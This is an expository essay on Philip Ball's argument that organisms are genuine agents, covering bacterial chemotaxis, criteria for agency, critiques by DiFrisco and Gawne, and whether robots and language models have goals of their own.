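# Philip Ball on agency in living things and what it implies for AI

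## What does Philip Ball mean by saying that living things have agency?

In biology, agency is the capacity of a living thing to pursue goals by acting on itself and its surroundings. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether organisms really have this capacity or only behave as if they did. The British science writer Philip Ball argues that they have it, and that biologists lose sight of what they study when they avoid saying so. Ball studied chemistry at Oxford and took a doctorate in physics at Bristol. He told the Templeton Ideas Podcast that he joined the journal Nature in 1988. He spent more than 20 years there as an editor and learned much of his biology on the job. In *Biology as its own metaphor*, an episode of the podcast Big Biology, he said that his qualifications for writing about biology are, on paper, "close to zero".

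He made the case in an Aeon essay in November 2020 and returned to it in *The Book of Minds* (2022). His most technical treatment is *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (April 2023), a research review for the John Templeton Foundation. *How Life Works*, published later in 2023, covers the last few decades of molecular and cell biology, and its ninth chapter is titled "Agency: How Life Gets Goals and Purposes". In February 2026 he discussed the argument with the philosopher Andrea Hiott for *How Life Works Beyond Genes*, an episode of her podcast Love & Philosophy released later that year. His latest statement is the essay *Is Life Just Different?*, published in Quanta Magazine in July 2026.

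In the 2023 review Ball defines agency as "the capacity to make goal-directed changes to one's self and environment". The term "goal-directed" excludes lifeless things that change their surroundings, such as the Sun, which warms the planets, or a cyclone, which wrecks whatever lies in its path. A cyclone resembles an organism in that it keeps its structure only while energy flows through it, but it has no goal. The Quanta Magazine essay describes agency, as one view among several, as the ability to set goals for the present moment and then to act on oneself and one's environment to reach them. This 2026 definition is stronger because it makes setting goals part of the capacity, while the 2023 sentence leaves open where the goals come from (though the rest of the review does not). Ball admits in the same essay that there is no agreed definition of agency, and that the idea could distract biologists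 from working out the mechanisms.

### Why biologists avoid talk of purpose

Teleology means explaining something by the purpose it serves. Ball gives several reasons why biologists have long distrusted it. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr associated the word with Aristotle's notion of a final cause, which in evolution would suggest a drive towards improvement or perfection that natural selection doesn't have. Others fear that talking about purpose brings back vitalism, the old doctrine that a special essence separates living matter from the rest. Worse, in their view, it might encourage intelligent design, the claim that living things were designed.

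They have some grounds for the fear. In the 2020 Aeon essay, Ball complained that biologists put scare quotes around the goals of cells, as when they say a bacterium is "trying" to do something. Mind Matters (2020), a news site on natural and artificial intelligence, quoted the passage after remarking that science cannot at present explain why living things strive to go on living and rocks do not. Mind Matters (2023) responded to another of his essays by asserting that material cells cannot create meaning and that only immaterial human minds contemplate purpose. Ball does not share this view. He writes in *How Life Works* that organisms consist of inanimate molecules and that biology has no need of vitalism.

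Purpose in a whole organism can also look like an illusion because molecular biologists explain cells by their molecules, and molecules have no purposes. Ball thinks this argument obviously fails, since molecules have no emotions either, and few people conclude that emotions are unreal.

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the term "teleonomy" as a substitute for "teleology", to describe behaviour that looks purposeful but results from lawful mechanism, with no final cause. Mayr and the molecular biologist Jacques Monod adopted the word in the 1960s and 1970s, but it never really caught on. Ball cites the philosophers Max Dresow and Alan Love, who think it deserved to fail because nobody had defined it clearly and its main attraction was that it let biologists avoid saying "teleology".

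Oddly, the same people accepted that living things have purposes. Monod called purpose "one of the fundamental characteristics common to all living beings without exception". Mayr agreed that organisms are goal-directed and attributed this to "an evolved program", which biologists usually equate with the genome. *Evolution and the Purposes of Life*, in The New Atlantis, adds the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky to the list and notes that biology textbooks still hardly mention purpose. Because biologists already accept that organisms have goals, Ball can focus on disputing the usual explanation, the genetic program, which holds that an organism's behaviour carries out instructions that evolution has shaped and the genes store.

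### A white blood cell, a pigeon and a hare

In the late 1950s David Rogers, a biologist at Vanderbilt University, filmed a human neutrophil (a kind of white blood cell) through a microscope. The neutrophil crawls between red blood cells after a single bacterium, which zigzags ahead of it until the neutrophil catches and engulfs it. Almost everyone who watches sees a hunter and its prey. Ball opens his 2023 review with the film, but acknowledges that the cell is presumably following a chemical trail and that the viewer supplies the story of the chase. The film therefore can't show that a neutrophil has a goal. Ball uses it to ask that we treat cells and people consistently. People accept purpose in their own behaviour without a worked-out theory of it, and he sees no obvious reason to rule it out for a cell before investigating.

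Ball uses a thought experiment based on the story, almost certainly false, that Galileo dropped weights from the Tower of Pisa. In this version, the weights are a cannonball and a pigeon. Newton's laws predict the cannonball's whole path. The pigeon breaks no physical law, but an observer on the tower can't use Newton's laws to predict where it will go. Aerodynamics explains how the pigeon can stay up, but to expect that it will, the observer also has to assume that it doesn't want to hit the ground. Ball takes this to show that goals help us predict behavior.

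Even if assuming that the pigeon has goals helps us predict what it will do, that doesn't show the goals are real. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it has them. Someone who takes this stance towards the pigeon makes the same prediction as someone who thinks its goals are real. Ball accepts this, but he wants to know why the stance helps us predict what pigeons do and not what cannonballs do.

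Ball's Quanta Magazine essay uses the example of a hare fleeing a fox to explain what genes do and do not decide. The hare's genes helped to build the networks of neurons that make fleeing possible, and they may have made it generally cautious. But Ball says the hare, not its genes, decides on the spot whether to dart left or right, hide, or turn and fight, based on what it can see and what it has learned. He also points out that the hare did not have the goal of escaping this fox until the fox turned up. A moment before, it was perhaps looking for food and watching for predators.

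This sort of goal, what an organism is trying to do now, is a proximate goal. Biologists often deal with purpose by saying that evolution has already set the goals, namely to survive and reproduce. In the February 2026 conversation, Ball replied that people seldom have these ultimate goals foremost in mind as they go about their day. He wants a cup of coffee because he is thirsty. Thirst has an evolutionary history, but making coffee is a proximate goal, and he sees such goals in primates, dogs and birds, and to some extent in plants. His reply seems right as far as it goes, because the hare has had the goal of survival all its life, so that goal alone can't explain why it turns left at a particular moment.

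Ball's claim that the hare is "genuinely trying" to escape, and doesn't merely look that way, goes further than the example does. The example shows that the goal is new and that the response depends on the circumstances. A critic can accept both points and still describe the hare as a flexible mechanism, as several of the biologists and philosophers in this dispute do.

### Goals, routes and the genetic program

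Ball's examples rest on the premise that a goal does not by itself determine how an organism will reach it. He calls this premise central to the notion of agency. If the surrounding water becomes warmer or saltier, an organism whose goal is to keep itself going might buffer its interior against the change, act on the water to restore the old conditions, or move somewhere else. Ball notes that biologists have no general theory of which option an organism will take.

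Growing bodies show a similar pattern. In the 1940s the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser studied amphibians whose cells were abnormally large because they contained extra chromosomes. The duct that gives rise to the kidney still formed as a tube, with its structure adjusted to the larger cells. Ball says only that it was as if the cells collectively knew what they were supposed to build. He leaves open whether such development has a real goal or simply settles into a stable state, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl.

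Ball argues that a genetic program cannot fully explain what organisms do. If "program" means a fixed sequence of instructions, it specifies one route, and an organism following it would fail as soon as something blocked that route. Mayr used the word more loosely and allowed for sources other than the genome. Ball objects that "program" then means only that organisms have goals and some means of pursuing them, which is what it was supposed to explain.

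The strict version has a second weakness, which Ball sets out in *We are not machines*, another essay for Aeon. Molecules in a cell jostle at random in a warm, wet medium. If life depended on reading out countless instructions accurately and in exactly the right order, errors would soon wreck it. Cells avoid this by working in a way that tolerates imprecision. In human cells, loose groups of molecules, rather than single switches, tend to turn genes on and off. Ball likes to compare these groups to committees. In the conversation with Love & Philosophy, he pointed out that people set up committees knowing that some members will be stuck in traffic, and that a quorum can still reach a sensible decision.

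Wieland Gevers, a medical biochemist, admires *How Life Works* but objects in his review, *Contesting the long leash of evolved genomes* (2024), that Ball systematically underrates the genome. He points out that identical twins nearly always look alike, and that the animals in the great herds of the African grasslands are close copies of one another. He concludes that the genome specifies both the parts of a body and how to put them together, and that it loosely controls the higher-level processes Ball describes.

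This is a serious objection to the book's claims about how bodies develop, but it has less force against the hare example. Gevers's evidence concerns anatomy, and two hares with identical bodies may still run in different directions from the same fox. Ball doesn't deny that genes build the animal that does the choosing. His argument rules out a genome that lists the animal's responses, but not one that gives the animal a general procedure for working them out. Someone could call that procedure a program without contradicting the example, so the disagreement is partly about the word "program".

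### Why evolution would produce agents

Ball gives a Darwinian account of where agency comes from. On the standard picture, when an environment changes, the organisms that happen to carry a helpful variant survive. Selection of this kind takes generations, so it can't help a hare that has only seconds to act. Ball argues that natural selection seems bound to favour the capacity to adjust behaviour, because an organism that can adjust to many different conditions will, other things being equal, do better than one that depends on a lucky mutation. In his words, agents have "some say in their own fitness".

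In February 2026 Ball told Love & Philosophy that "there is no genomic lookup table", meaning that the genome contains no list pairing each situation an animal might face with a response. Evolution could not produce one because animals keep meeting situations that none of their ancestors met. Instead it produces brains, or simpler cognitive systems, which work by rules of thumb and sometimes get things wrong. The resulting goals are ones "the entity sets in the moment, in its context". Ball concludes that a brain with this much freedom will sometimes produce behavior that hinders the spread of the genes that helped to build it, which many biologists have found puzzling. People do destructive things, and some of what they do means that they never pass on their genes. Ball thinks we should expect this from an organ that has to be autonomous to be useful.

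The argument from new situations is much stronger for some organisms than for others. Ball said in the same conversation that the bacterium E. coli seldom deals with novelty this way and usually dies if it meets something very different. He thinks that organisms need more agency as they become more complex, and that genes may come closer to being in control in bacteria. But he also thinks that even the simplest forms of life probably have some degree of agency. For bacteria, that claim has to rest on other evidence, such as the way they combine several signals before they move.

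Ball told Hiott that evolution produces entities that have goals, but he saw no reason to suppose that evolution itself has one. He called himself agnostic about whether it has a direction. He had been slightly more receptive to the idea in his 2023 Templeton review, where he asked whether the agency of organisms might steer evolution towards certain outcomes but left the question open.

For Ball, agency doesn't require consciousness either. He quotes Aristotle, who thought it absurd to deny purpose just because nobody can see the agent deliberating. Ball says an organism has a reason for what it does if it has combined what it senses with its own internal state and selected one of the responses available to it. His standard example is a bacterium that swims towards a nutrient and ignores a chemical with no food value. Only the nutrient matters to the bacterium, and Ball calls that a kind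 of meaning, though he told the Templeton Ideas Podcast that nobody knows for sure whether bacteria experience anything. He uses the everyday words "reason", "decision" and "meaning" without the conscious thinker they usually imply. That makes it easier to believe that a bacterium is an agent, but harder to say how the claim differs from an ordinary description of a cell responding to chemicals.

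## What makes an organism an agent, and does the idea explain anything?

Ball needs a way to tell a bacterium that acts from a chemical system that merely reacts. In his 2023 review he adopts three criteria from *Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, who work in cognitive science. They start from a description they expect nobody to dispute, that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. Such a system must set itself apart from its surroundings (individuality), be a source of activity and not only be moved by outside forces (interactional asymmetry), and regulate its activity by some standard of success and failure (normativity).

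### Three criteria and a swimming bacterium

A bacterium searches for food by chemotaxis, swimming with whiplike appendages called flagella. The cell runs forward when the flagella turn together like a corkscrew, but if they thrash out of step, it tumbles and ends up pointing in a random direction. During a run, sensors in the cell wall measure the concentration of nutrient, and the cell compares each reading with an earlier one. If the concentration hasn't risen, the cell tumbles and tries another direction. This cuts short the runs that take it the wrong way, so on average it moves toward the food without ever working out where the food is.

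The bacterium has individuality because it maintains its own boundary, a membrane that keeps its interior chemically different from the water outside whether or not anyone is observing it. A desk, a lamp and some paper make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every system depended on an observer like this, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues think living things stop this regress because they maintain their own boundaries.

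Interactional asymmetry is harder to define. A bacterium that swims is doing something, while one that drifts on a current is not. Ball describes the agent as steering, meaning that it adjusts how its surroundings affect it. He doesn't rely on the more obvious criterion, that an agent spends its own energy, because a gliding bird spends very little. The wind carries the bird, and it steers with small movements of its wings. The swimming bacterium meets both criteria, since it uses its own energy and changes course according to what it senses.

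Normativity arises because a cell can fail. It exists only as long as it keeps taking in energy and repairing itself, so a run towards food is good for the cell and a run away from it is bad. Ball stresses that the cell has the goal of maintaining itself from the start, because without that activity there would be no cell. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that even very simple protocells are agents. They add that anything with the right organization would also be an agent, living or not.

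It is awkward for Ball if every living cell meets the criteria, because "agent" then applies to exactly the same organisms as "living thing", and biologists can't use the criteria to describe how a bacterium differs from a hare. Agency would have to come in degrees or kinds to describe that difference.

### What Ball takes from Potter and Mitchell

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list eight criteria and expect organisms to score differently on each. They argue that a whole organism can cause its actions, against the view that the real cause is always something in the environment or some part inside the organism. Ball draws most on four of their ideas.

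An agent is active even before anything outside acts on it. The molecules in a cell constantly react with one another, which keeps the cell going, and a signal from outside only adjusts this activity. A piston, by contrast, stays still until the gas pressure changes.

An agent is also an integrated whole. In chemotaxis, a signal passes from a cell's receptor through a chemical relay to its flagellum. Potter and Mitchell point out that the cell's metabolic state constantly alters how this chain works, so the same stimulus can lead to different behaviour, and the chain alone is not the cause of the swimming. It looks self-contained only because experimenters hold the metabolic state constant while they study it.

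A rise in nutrient triggers a longer run, but a full explanation must also include what happened to the cell's ancestors, which is why it responds to that nutrient in that way. Potter and Mitchell call the rise in nutrient the triggering cause and the ancestral history the structuring cause.

Finally, an agent acts for reasons. The structuring cause allows Potter and Mitchell to say that the bacterium has a reason to swim up the gradient, without implying that it is aware of one.

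Ball differs from Potter and Mitchell on the role of randomness. They think agency requires some randomness at the lowest physical level, since otherwise the particles would determine everything and leave the agent nothing to do. Ball doubts that quantum randomness has much to do with agency, because an organism can't manipulate it.

Ball's sources also disagree about what sets the standard of success for a cell, and he doesn't address this. For Barandiaran and colleagues, the standard comes from what the cell must do now to stay in existence. For Potter and Mitchell, it comes from natural selection. Food means something good to a bacterium because its ancestors did well by moving towards it. A cell that came together by chance, with no ancestors, would have goals on the first view but not on the second. The choice matters to Ball because, if selection supplies the goals, critics who say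 goal-directedness is simply adaptation are at least half right.

### How a signal comes to matter

Ball's claim that organisms make meaning builds on these criteria. He means that an organism's goals and condition determine which features of the world matter to it. His example of the bacterium that ignores a chemical with no food value shows a preference that evolution could have fixed in advance. Habituation is a better example because the meaning changes within one lifetime. Some plants respond to a stimulus at first but ignore it once it has proved harmless. In Ball's terms, the stimulus has lost its meaning for the plant. Similarly, a foraging honeybee's waggle dance shows other bees where food is, but whether each bee goes depends on its own experience. Ball suggests thinking of sensory input to an agent as "a suggestion rather than a command".

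He makes the same point with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that James Clerk Maxwell proposed in 1867. The demon guards a trapdoor between two boxes of gas and lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, so that one box heats up and the other cools. It has to measure the molecules' speeds and remember them briefly, but it can ignore whether a molecule is oxygen or nitrogen. If it wanted to separate the oxygen from the nitrogen instead, it would need to know each molecule's type and could ignore its speed. The same information is available in both cases, but which of it is useful depends on the demon's goal.

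This is a clear and modest sense of "meaning", but it depends on our already knowing the goal. Maxwell stipulated the demon's goal, and nobody can do that for a bacterium, so biologists need some way of discovering an organism's goals from observation.

### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

Ball discusses a proposal that goes back to the philosopher Ernest Nagel and that Lee and McShea developed in 2020. Their version breaks goal-directedness into two measurable tendencies. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance. Plasticity, in their sense, is the tendency to reach the same end from many starting points. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) illustrates both with a dung beetle leaving a crowded pile of dung. The beetle gets away wherever in the pile it starts, even if obstacles force it to turn back briefly. A bacterium climbing a gradient shows the same two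 tendencies.

However, lifeless things show these features too. Ball gives the example of a planet, whose orbit, he says, should recover its form after a passing comet disturbs it. This isn't quite right, since a nudged planet normally stays in a slightly different orbit. His other example, a ball in a bowl, avoids this problem. The ball rolls back to the bottom after a push and gets there from any side, yet nobody thinks it is trying to.

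*Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025), the most detailed critique of the concept, adds cases from biology. Animals move persistently towards death and reach it from many starting points, but death is not their goal. Gravity keeps most organisms close to the ground, and that isn't a goal either. The paper quotes the philosopher Samir Okasha, who argues that the same behaviour always fits many possible goals. Persistence and plasticity may be necessary for goal-directedness, but measuring them does not show what the goal is, or whether there is one. Ball partly accepts this. He expects no sharp line between goals that an organism arrives at by something like deliberation and stable states that physics would take it to anyway.

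Ball also draws on a result in thermodynamics. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, considered a system, which could be as small as a single molecule, in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature while some outside signal changes step by step. At each step the state of the system carries some information about the signal's present value, $I_{\text{mem}}$, and some about its next value, $I_{\text{pred}}$. They proved that

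$$\beta\,\langle W_{\text{diss}}\rangle = I_{\text{mem}} - I_{\text{pred}}$$

Here $\langle W_{\text{diss}}\rangle$ is the average work lost for good while the signal moves from one value to the next. The factor $\beta$ is 1 divided by the product of the temperature and Boltzmann's constant, and it converts energy into units of information. The energy wasted at each change of the signal is proportional to the information the system holds about the present that is useless for predicting what comes next.

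If the signal is a new coin toss at every step and the system's state records the latest toss, the system holds one bit that is useless for predicting the next toss. At room temperature, this wastes about 0.017 electronvolts of energy per step. A cell gets roughly 0.5 electronvolts from one molecule of its fuel, ATP. If the next toss could be reliably predicted from the latest one, the same record would waste no energy.

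The equation covers only the moments when the signal changes. The system can lose more energy as it settles afterwards, so over a whole run the useless information sets a minimum for the total waste. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found that in simple models the waste falls to this minimum when the signal changes extremely slowly.

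It follows that any system with a memory must predict its surroundings to run as efficiently as possible. Ball infers that organisms under pressure to save energy will tend to become "prediction machines", which is plausible. But the result has much less to do with agency than its place in his review suggests. Still and colleagues apply it to molecular machines such as kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo around the cell, and few people would call kinesin an agent. Their derivation also assumes that the system has no effect on the signal. A swimming bacterium does affect it, because moving changes the concentrations the bacterium will meet next, and acting on the world in this way is supposed to be what makes it an agent. Finally, the equation has no term for a goal. Ball writes that collecting information of no use to a system's goal makes the system less efficient, but in the equation only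 information that fails to predict the signal lowers efficiency. By that measure, a cell could track something perfectly predictable but unimportant to it without becoming less efficient.

### DiFrisco and Gawne's critique

Even if nobody can yet measure agency, the concept may be useful if it explains something, but DiFrisco and Gawne argue that it doesn't. They call it a concept without a research program. They criticize the idea that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They think biologists who use the word "agency" are either renaming something familiar or appealing to a power that nobody can test.

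Biologists explain wound healing by signalling molecules and feedback between cells, and they explain by natural selection why the feedback is tuned so well. Adding that the body is an agent pursuing the goal of healing gives experimenters nothing to vary and doesn't predict when healing will go wrong. DiFrisco and Gawne treat decisions in the same way. The bacterium E. coli switches to digesting lactose when glucose runs low, and some biologists call this a choice. The switch has two stable states, but so do many lifeless systems, including the convection patterns that form in a heated fluid. DiFrisco and Gawne ask why the fluid isn't an agent too if switching makes the bacterium one.

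They also answer Potter and Mitchell's argument from integration. If the cell's metabolic state changes how it swims, biologists can include that state in the mechanism. Nobody can test whether the whole cell is the cause, because any experiment that disturbs the whole also disturbs its parts. This seems right as a point about experiments. Potter and Mitchell can still describe the enlarged mechanism as the cell acting, but then both sides expect the same experimental results.

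DiFrisco and Gawne's most important demand is for evidence of a goal other than what the organism ends up doing. Without it, explaining behaviour by the goal is circular. If a stem cell fails to differentiate and dies, for example, the outcome alone doesn't show whether its goal was to differentiate or to die. People can report their goals, but for organisms that can't, DiFrisco and Gawne think only natural selection can provide this evidence. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water, and we count this as an error because selection shaped the behaviour for laying eggs in water.

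DiFrisco also told Quanta Magazine that some people exploit the ambiguity of the word "agency" to suggest that biology needs "some quasi-spiritual reality". Nothing in Ball's 2023 review suggests that he does this, though readers may wonder because he wrote it for the John Templeton Foundation, which funds work on religion as well as science. He sets out in the review to explain agency "without appeal to extra-physical influences".

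### Ball's replies

Ball answered the critique at length in *A response to 'Biological agency'*. He accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error because they treat agency as a theory that competes with mechanism and selection, when it is a phenomenon that mechanisms produce. He compares agency to photosynthesis. One could describe photosynthesis as light absorption followed by a series of electron transfers and ask what the word adds, but no biologist wants to give it up. He adds that although natural selection "delivers" goal-directed behaviour, biologists still have to find out how it works, just as saying that hands evolved because they are useful doesn't explain how an embryo grows one.

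This answers the charge of mysticism and the idea that anyone must choose between agency and natural selection. But if agency is a phenomenon, it is something for biologists to explain, as DiFrisco and Gawne say of goal-directed behaviour. The comparison with photosynthesis is also imperfect, because biologists agree on what photosynthesis is and can measure how fast a leaf is doing it. Ball admits that they can't yet do either for agency.

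Ball concedes that DiFrisco and Gawne have "a good point" in demanding evidence. He replies that a fox that fails to catch a hare was still trying to catch it, and that researchers can in principle find the decision-making circuits in its brain. For simpler cases, he points to the machinery cells use to repair mistakes in copying DNA, and argues that there can be no mistakes without a goal.

The fox is a good answer, since a brain circuit is evidence of a goal besides the outcome itself. Error correction is a weaker answer because, although it shows that cells have standards, DiFrisco and Gawne can say that selection set those standards. Ball agrees, writing that "evolution introduces goals". He is also unfair to them when he says they restrict cognition to humans, since they allow that psychological explanation may suit other animals with complex nervous systems, such as primates.

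Okasha's simpler objection, which he made to Quanta Magazine, is that agency often seems to be "a fancy synonym" for behavioural plasticity, meaning the ability to respond in different ways to the same stimulus. (Lee and McShea use "plasticity" to mean reaching one end from many starting points.) The three criteria give Ball a partial answer, because they require a system that maintains itself and for which things can go well or badly, and flexible behaviour alone doesn't guarantee that. But he hasn't shown that these extra requirements lead to predictions that a biologist studying plasticity would miss.

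The biologist Sonia Sultan, with Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh, argued in 2022 that agency fills gaps left by gene-centred accounts of how organisms get their traits, how they inherit them and how new traits arise. They define agency as the capacity of a living system to take part in its own persistence and functioning by regulating itself in response to conditions. Sultan told Quanta Magazine that DiFrisco and Gawne had misread this work, that it involves nothing "spooky", and that the existence of agency across life is a testable hypothesis. She answers the charge of mysticism but doesn't show that filling the gaps requires the concept of agency. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that environments and whole tissues influence development, but think ordinary mechanistic research can deal with these influences.

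Ball's evolutionary example is behavioural drive. Some animals try a new food or move into a new habitat, which exposes them to new selection pressures, so their descendants evolve in a different direction. In the related Baldwin effect, selection eventually makes a learned behaviour innate. No gene made the first animal try the new food, and Ball concludes that it is too late to keep agency out of evolutionary theory. The example shows that what organisms do can redirect their evolution. But evolutionary biologists worked this out without calling it agency, as Okasha's objection would lead us to expect.

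### Really trying, or only as if

Dennett's intentional stance leaves open the question behind these arguments, which is whether organisms have goals or whether it merely helps us to treat them as if they did. DiFrisco regards talk of an organism's decisions as a convenient shorthand for a complicated mechanism, but Ball insists that the hare really is trying to escape.

Explanations in terms of goals can be useful whether or not the goals are real, so their usefulness doesn't show that organisms have goals. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, find that these explanations can be shorter than step-by-step ones, take less computation and suggest hypotheses about what a structure is for. Nor does the success of a model that leaves out goals show that there are none. Ball's 2023 review mentions models of crowds that treat pedestrians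 as particles that repel one another. These models can work well even though pedestrians have destinations.

Potter and Mitchell argue more directly, from how neurons work. A neuron fires when enough signals reach it within a short time, and the exact timing of each signal usually makes no difference. Many microscopic arrangements would have had the same effect, so they say that the overall pattern causes the firing, not the particular arrangement. In an organism, they say, the pattern has its effect because of what it means to the whole animal. The point about patterns is convincing, but it applies equally to a thermostat, which responds to the temperature of a room whatever the individual air molecules are doing. Only the appeal to meaning separates the hare from the thermostat, and Potter and Mitchell think meaning comes from evolution and learning.

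Ball has good reason to say that a hare is "trying" to escape a fox, because its brain can register the fox, weigh up the terrain and change plan. When he applies the word to bacteria, it means only that the cell maintains itself, steers, and can succeed or fail. Someone could accept all of that and still prefer not to call it trying, without making a factual mistake.

In July 2026 Ball conceded that there is not yet a proper theory of agency that could support a research program. Such a theory would have to explain how organisms settle on their goals, whether molecules or neurons represent those goals, and how an organism combines information about its surroundings and its own state to make a decision. It would also need a way to measure how much agency an organism has, or what kind. Potter told Quanta Magazine that developing such measures would be the main way to make agency a scientific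 concept. Ball is "cautiously optimistic", partly because organisms that seem to have more agency also seem to have molecular pathways that are more sensitive to context. Researchers could test that correlation, but they would first need a measure of agency that doesn't simply measure how flexibly an organism behaves.

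## Why does Ball say that machines have no goals of their own?

Ball says that organisms are not machines. He also says that the machines people have built so far, including computers, have no goals of their own. These claims are easy to confuse, but someone could accept either one and reject the other.

### Organisms and the machine metaphor

According to Ball, most modern biologists tend to regard cells as sophisticated machines. He objects that cells don't work like the machines people make. In a clock, each wheel turns the next and does the same job whatever the rest of the clock is doing. Potter and Mitchell describe such a machine as "pushed around by its own component parts". In a cell, the whole also changes the parts. Before a human cell makes a protein from a gene, it copies the gene into RNA, and a molecular complex called the spliceosome edits the copy. The editing can depend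 on the state of the whole cell, so the same gene can produce different proteins in different tissues. The groups of molecules that switch genes on and off can also work with a member missing, whereas a clock stops if it loses a single wheel.

Cells also use far less energy to compute than computers do. Erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit. Ball reports that the best computers use many orders of magnitude more than this minimum, while the physicist David Wolpert estimates that all the computation in a cell uses only about ten times the minimum.

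These differences don't show that computers lack goals. A chip as efficient as a cell could still serve only its users' goals. And something that works quite unlike a cell might have goals of its own, unless there is a reason why only cell-like things can have them.

The contrast with clockwork is also weaker for recent AI than for older machines. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, computes each word from billions of adjustable numbers, and changing one of them usually makes little difference. In that respect it is more like a committee than a clock, though Ball doesn't make this comparison. The resemblance doesn't give language models goals, but it means Ball needs a separate argument about where a machine's goals come from.

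### The imposed-goal argument

In the 2023 review, Ball writes that programming a robot can give it only "a kind of pseudo-agency", because its designer imposes the goal and the robot doesn't generate it. He notes that people in robotics and AI research sometimes call a system an agent if it responds to its surroundings in any way, but biologists usually require more.

A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can find its own way around a chair. Its goal does not fix its route, and Ball considers this flexibility central to agency. But clean floors matter to the owner, not to the robot. If it never cleans again, it will still be a robot vacuum cleaner, whereas a bacterium that stops feeding eventually falls apart. The robot could also sit in its box for a year before anyone gave it a goal, while a cell has goals for as long as it exists.

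Something that people design can still have goals of its own. Ball's review also discusses xenobots, artificial living systems that researchers make from cells freed from the usual constraints of development, and tissues that engineers grow from stem cells. He describes the building blocks of such tissues as having "plans of their own". An engineer has to find out what the cells tend to do and guide them towards the result she wants. Unlike a robot's parts, the cells had goals before she started working with them.

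Ball also writes that no artificial system so far has a persuasive claim to agency. He cites a 2018 paper by the philosopher Álvaro Moreno, which predates today's chatbots. According to Ball, Moreno denies agency to computer simulations called cellular automata and to collections of self-propelled particles, because the individual components of these systems have no goals. That can't be a general test, because the molecules in a cell have no goals either, and Ball thinks the cell is an agent. So the review's case against machines depends mostly on the imposed-goal argument.

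### Mindless machines and the space of possible minds

Ball had already made stronger claims in *The Book of Minds*, which came out in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. In *All manner of mind*, a review of the book, the philosopher Robert Francescotti (2023) quotes its claims that "every robot and computer ever built (on this planet) is mindless" and that "meaning exists for us and not for machines". Ball's reason for the second claim is that we evolved with innate goals, while people built machines to perform tasks.

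The claim about meaning is the relevant one, and it is an early version of the imposed-goal argument. The claim about minds has little to do with goals. Under the book's working definition, an entity has a mind only if there is something it is like to be that entity, so a mindless computer is one without experiences. Ball doesn't think agency requires consciousness, so by his standards a machine could be mindless and still be an agent.

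Francescotti finds neither claim well supported. He praises Ball's account of how human minds differ from AI, but says these differences don't prove that every machine is mindless. He also thinks the claims are hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. Ball borrows the phrase "the space of possible minds" from the philosopher Aaron Sloman, and agrees with him that we should expect minds to vary greatly and should not look for a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. Yet Ball places every existing machine among the things that don't.

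Ball himself worried in the book that he "might be merely repeating the bias against animal minds" that he had criticised in earlier chapters. Other animals, though, share ancestors with us, and many have similar nervous systems, which is some reason to expect similar capacities. That reason doesn't apply to computers. Francescotti's logical point still holds, because lacking one reason to believe in machine minds doesn't prove that there are none. Francescotti adds that he can't be sure what Ball would say about AI developed after the book was finished.

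A few months later, after the release of the language model GPT-4, Ball wrote *Can machines think?* for Prospect's summer 2023 issue. He says we needn't dwell on whether such models are conscious, and that it is easier to work out whether they have agency, meaning that "intrinsic motivation and autonomous goals" drive their actions. He reports that the prevailing view is that they don't. A Microsoft team that studied GPT-4 described giving language models agency as "a fascinating and important direction for future work", while others thought it might be deeply reckless.

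This is more cautious than the book. Ball reports what most people think and doesn't himself argue that language models cannot have goals. He does explain why their conversation is poor evidence either way. Psychological tests are based on the assumption that the test-taker reasons at least roughly as humans do, from motives and goals. A language model probably reaches the right answer by shortcuts, which would be almost impossible to spot among so many parameters. He compares this to programming a new Apple laptop to behave exactly like a 1980s Atari, although the two run on entirely different software.

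The point resembles his warning about the film of the neutrophil. It leaves open whether language models have goals of a kind that human tests don't detect. In Prospect, Ball suggests that the models might be a new kind of mind that doesn't map easily onto ours. He also suggests that researchers should study their behaviour as they study animal behaviour, without assuming that it comes from minds like ours.

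### The objection from training

The strongest objection to the argument that machines' goals are merely imposed on them compares training with evolution. The objection is not Ball's, but he does say that evolution introduces goals. Evolution gave organisms their basic goals, just as training gives AI models theirs, and neither process prescribes how to reach them. If every goal that comes from outside is merely imposed, then so is a hare's goal of staying alive.

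The developers of a neural network begin with connections of random strength. They score the network's outputs and adjust the connections to make outputs like the better ones more likely. After a huge number of repetitions, the network scores well. The developers chose the scoring, but they didn't write the procedure the network uses, and they often can't say what it is. Ball's word "programming" therefore fits a factory robot much better than a trained model.

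One possible reply is that an organism sets proximate goals, as the hare does when the fox turns up, but a chess program that learned by playing against itself, rewarded only for winning, seems to do something very similar. If its opponent leaves a bishop exposed, the program might spend the next six moves trapping it. Nobody gave the program that goal, and it didn't have it until the bishop moved.

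Setting proximate goals doesn't by itself separate organisms from machines. The chess program may only calculate, without really wanting the bishop, but Ball can't yet say how a hare's brain represents its goals, or whether it does, so he can't show that the program lacks what the hare has. The hare also has to balance food, safety and rest in a changing world, while the program only plays chess, and Ball does say that only living things seem capable of "relatively open-ended and improvisational behaviour". This difference is real, but it is one of degree, and it shrinks as AI systems take on more varied tasks.

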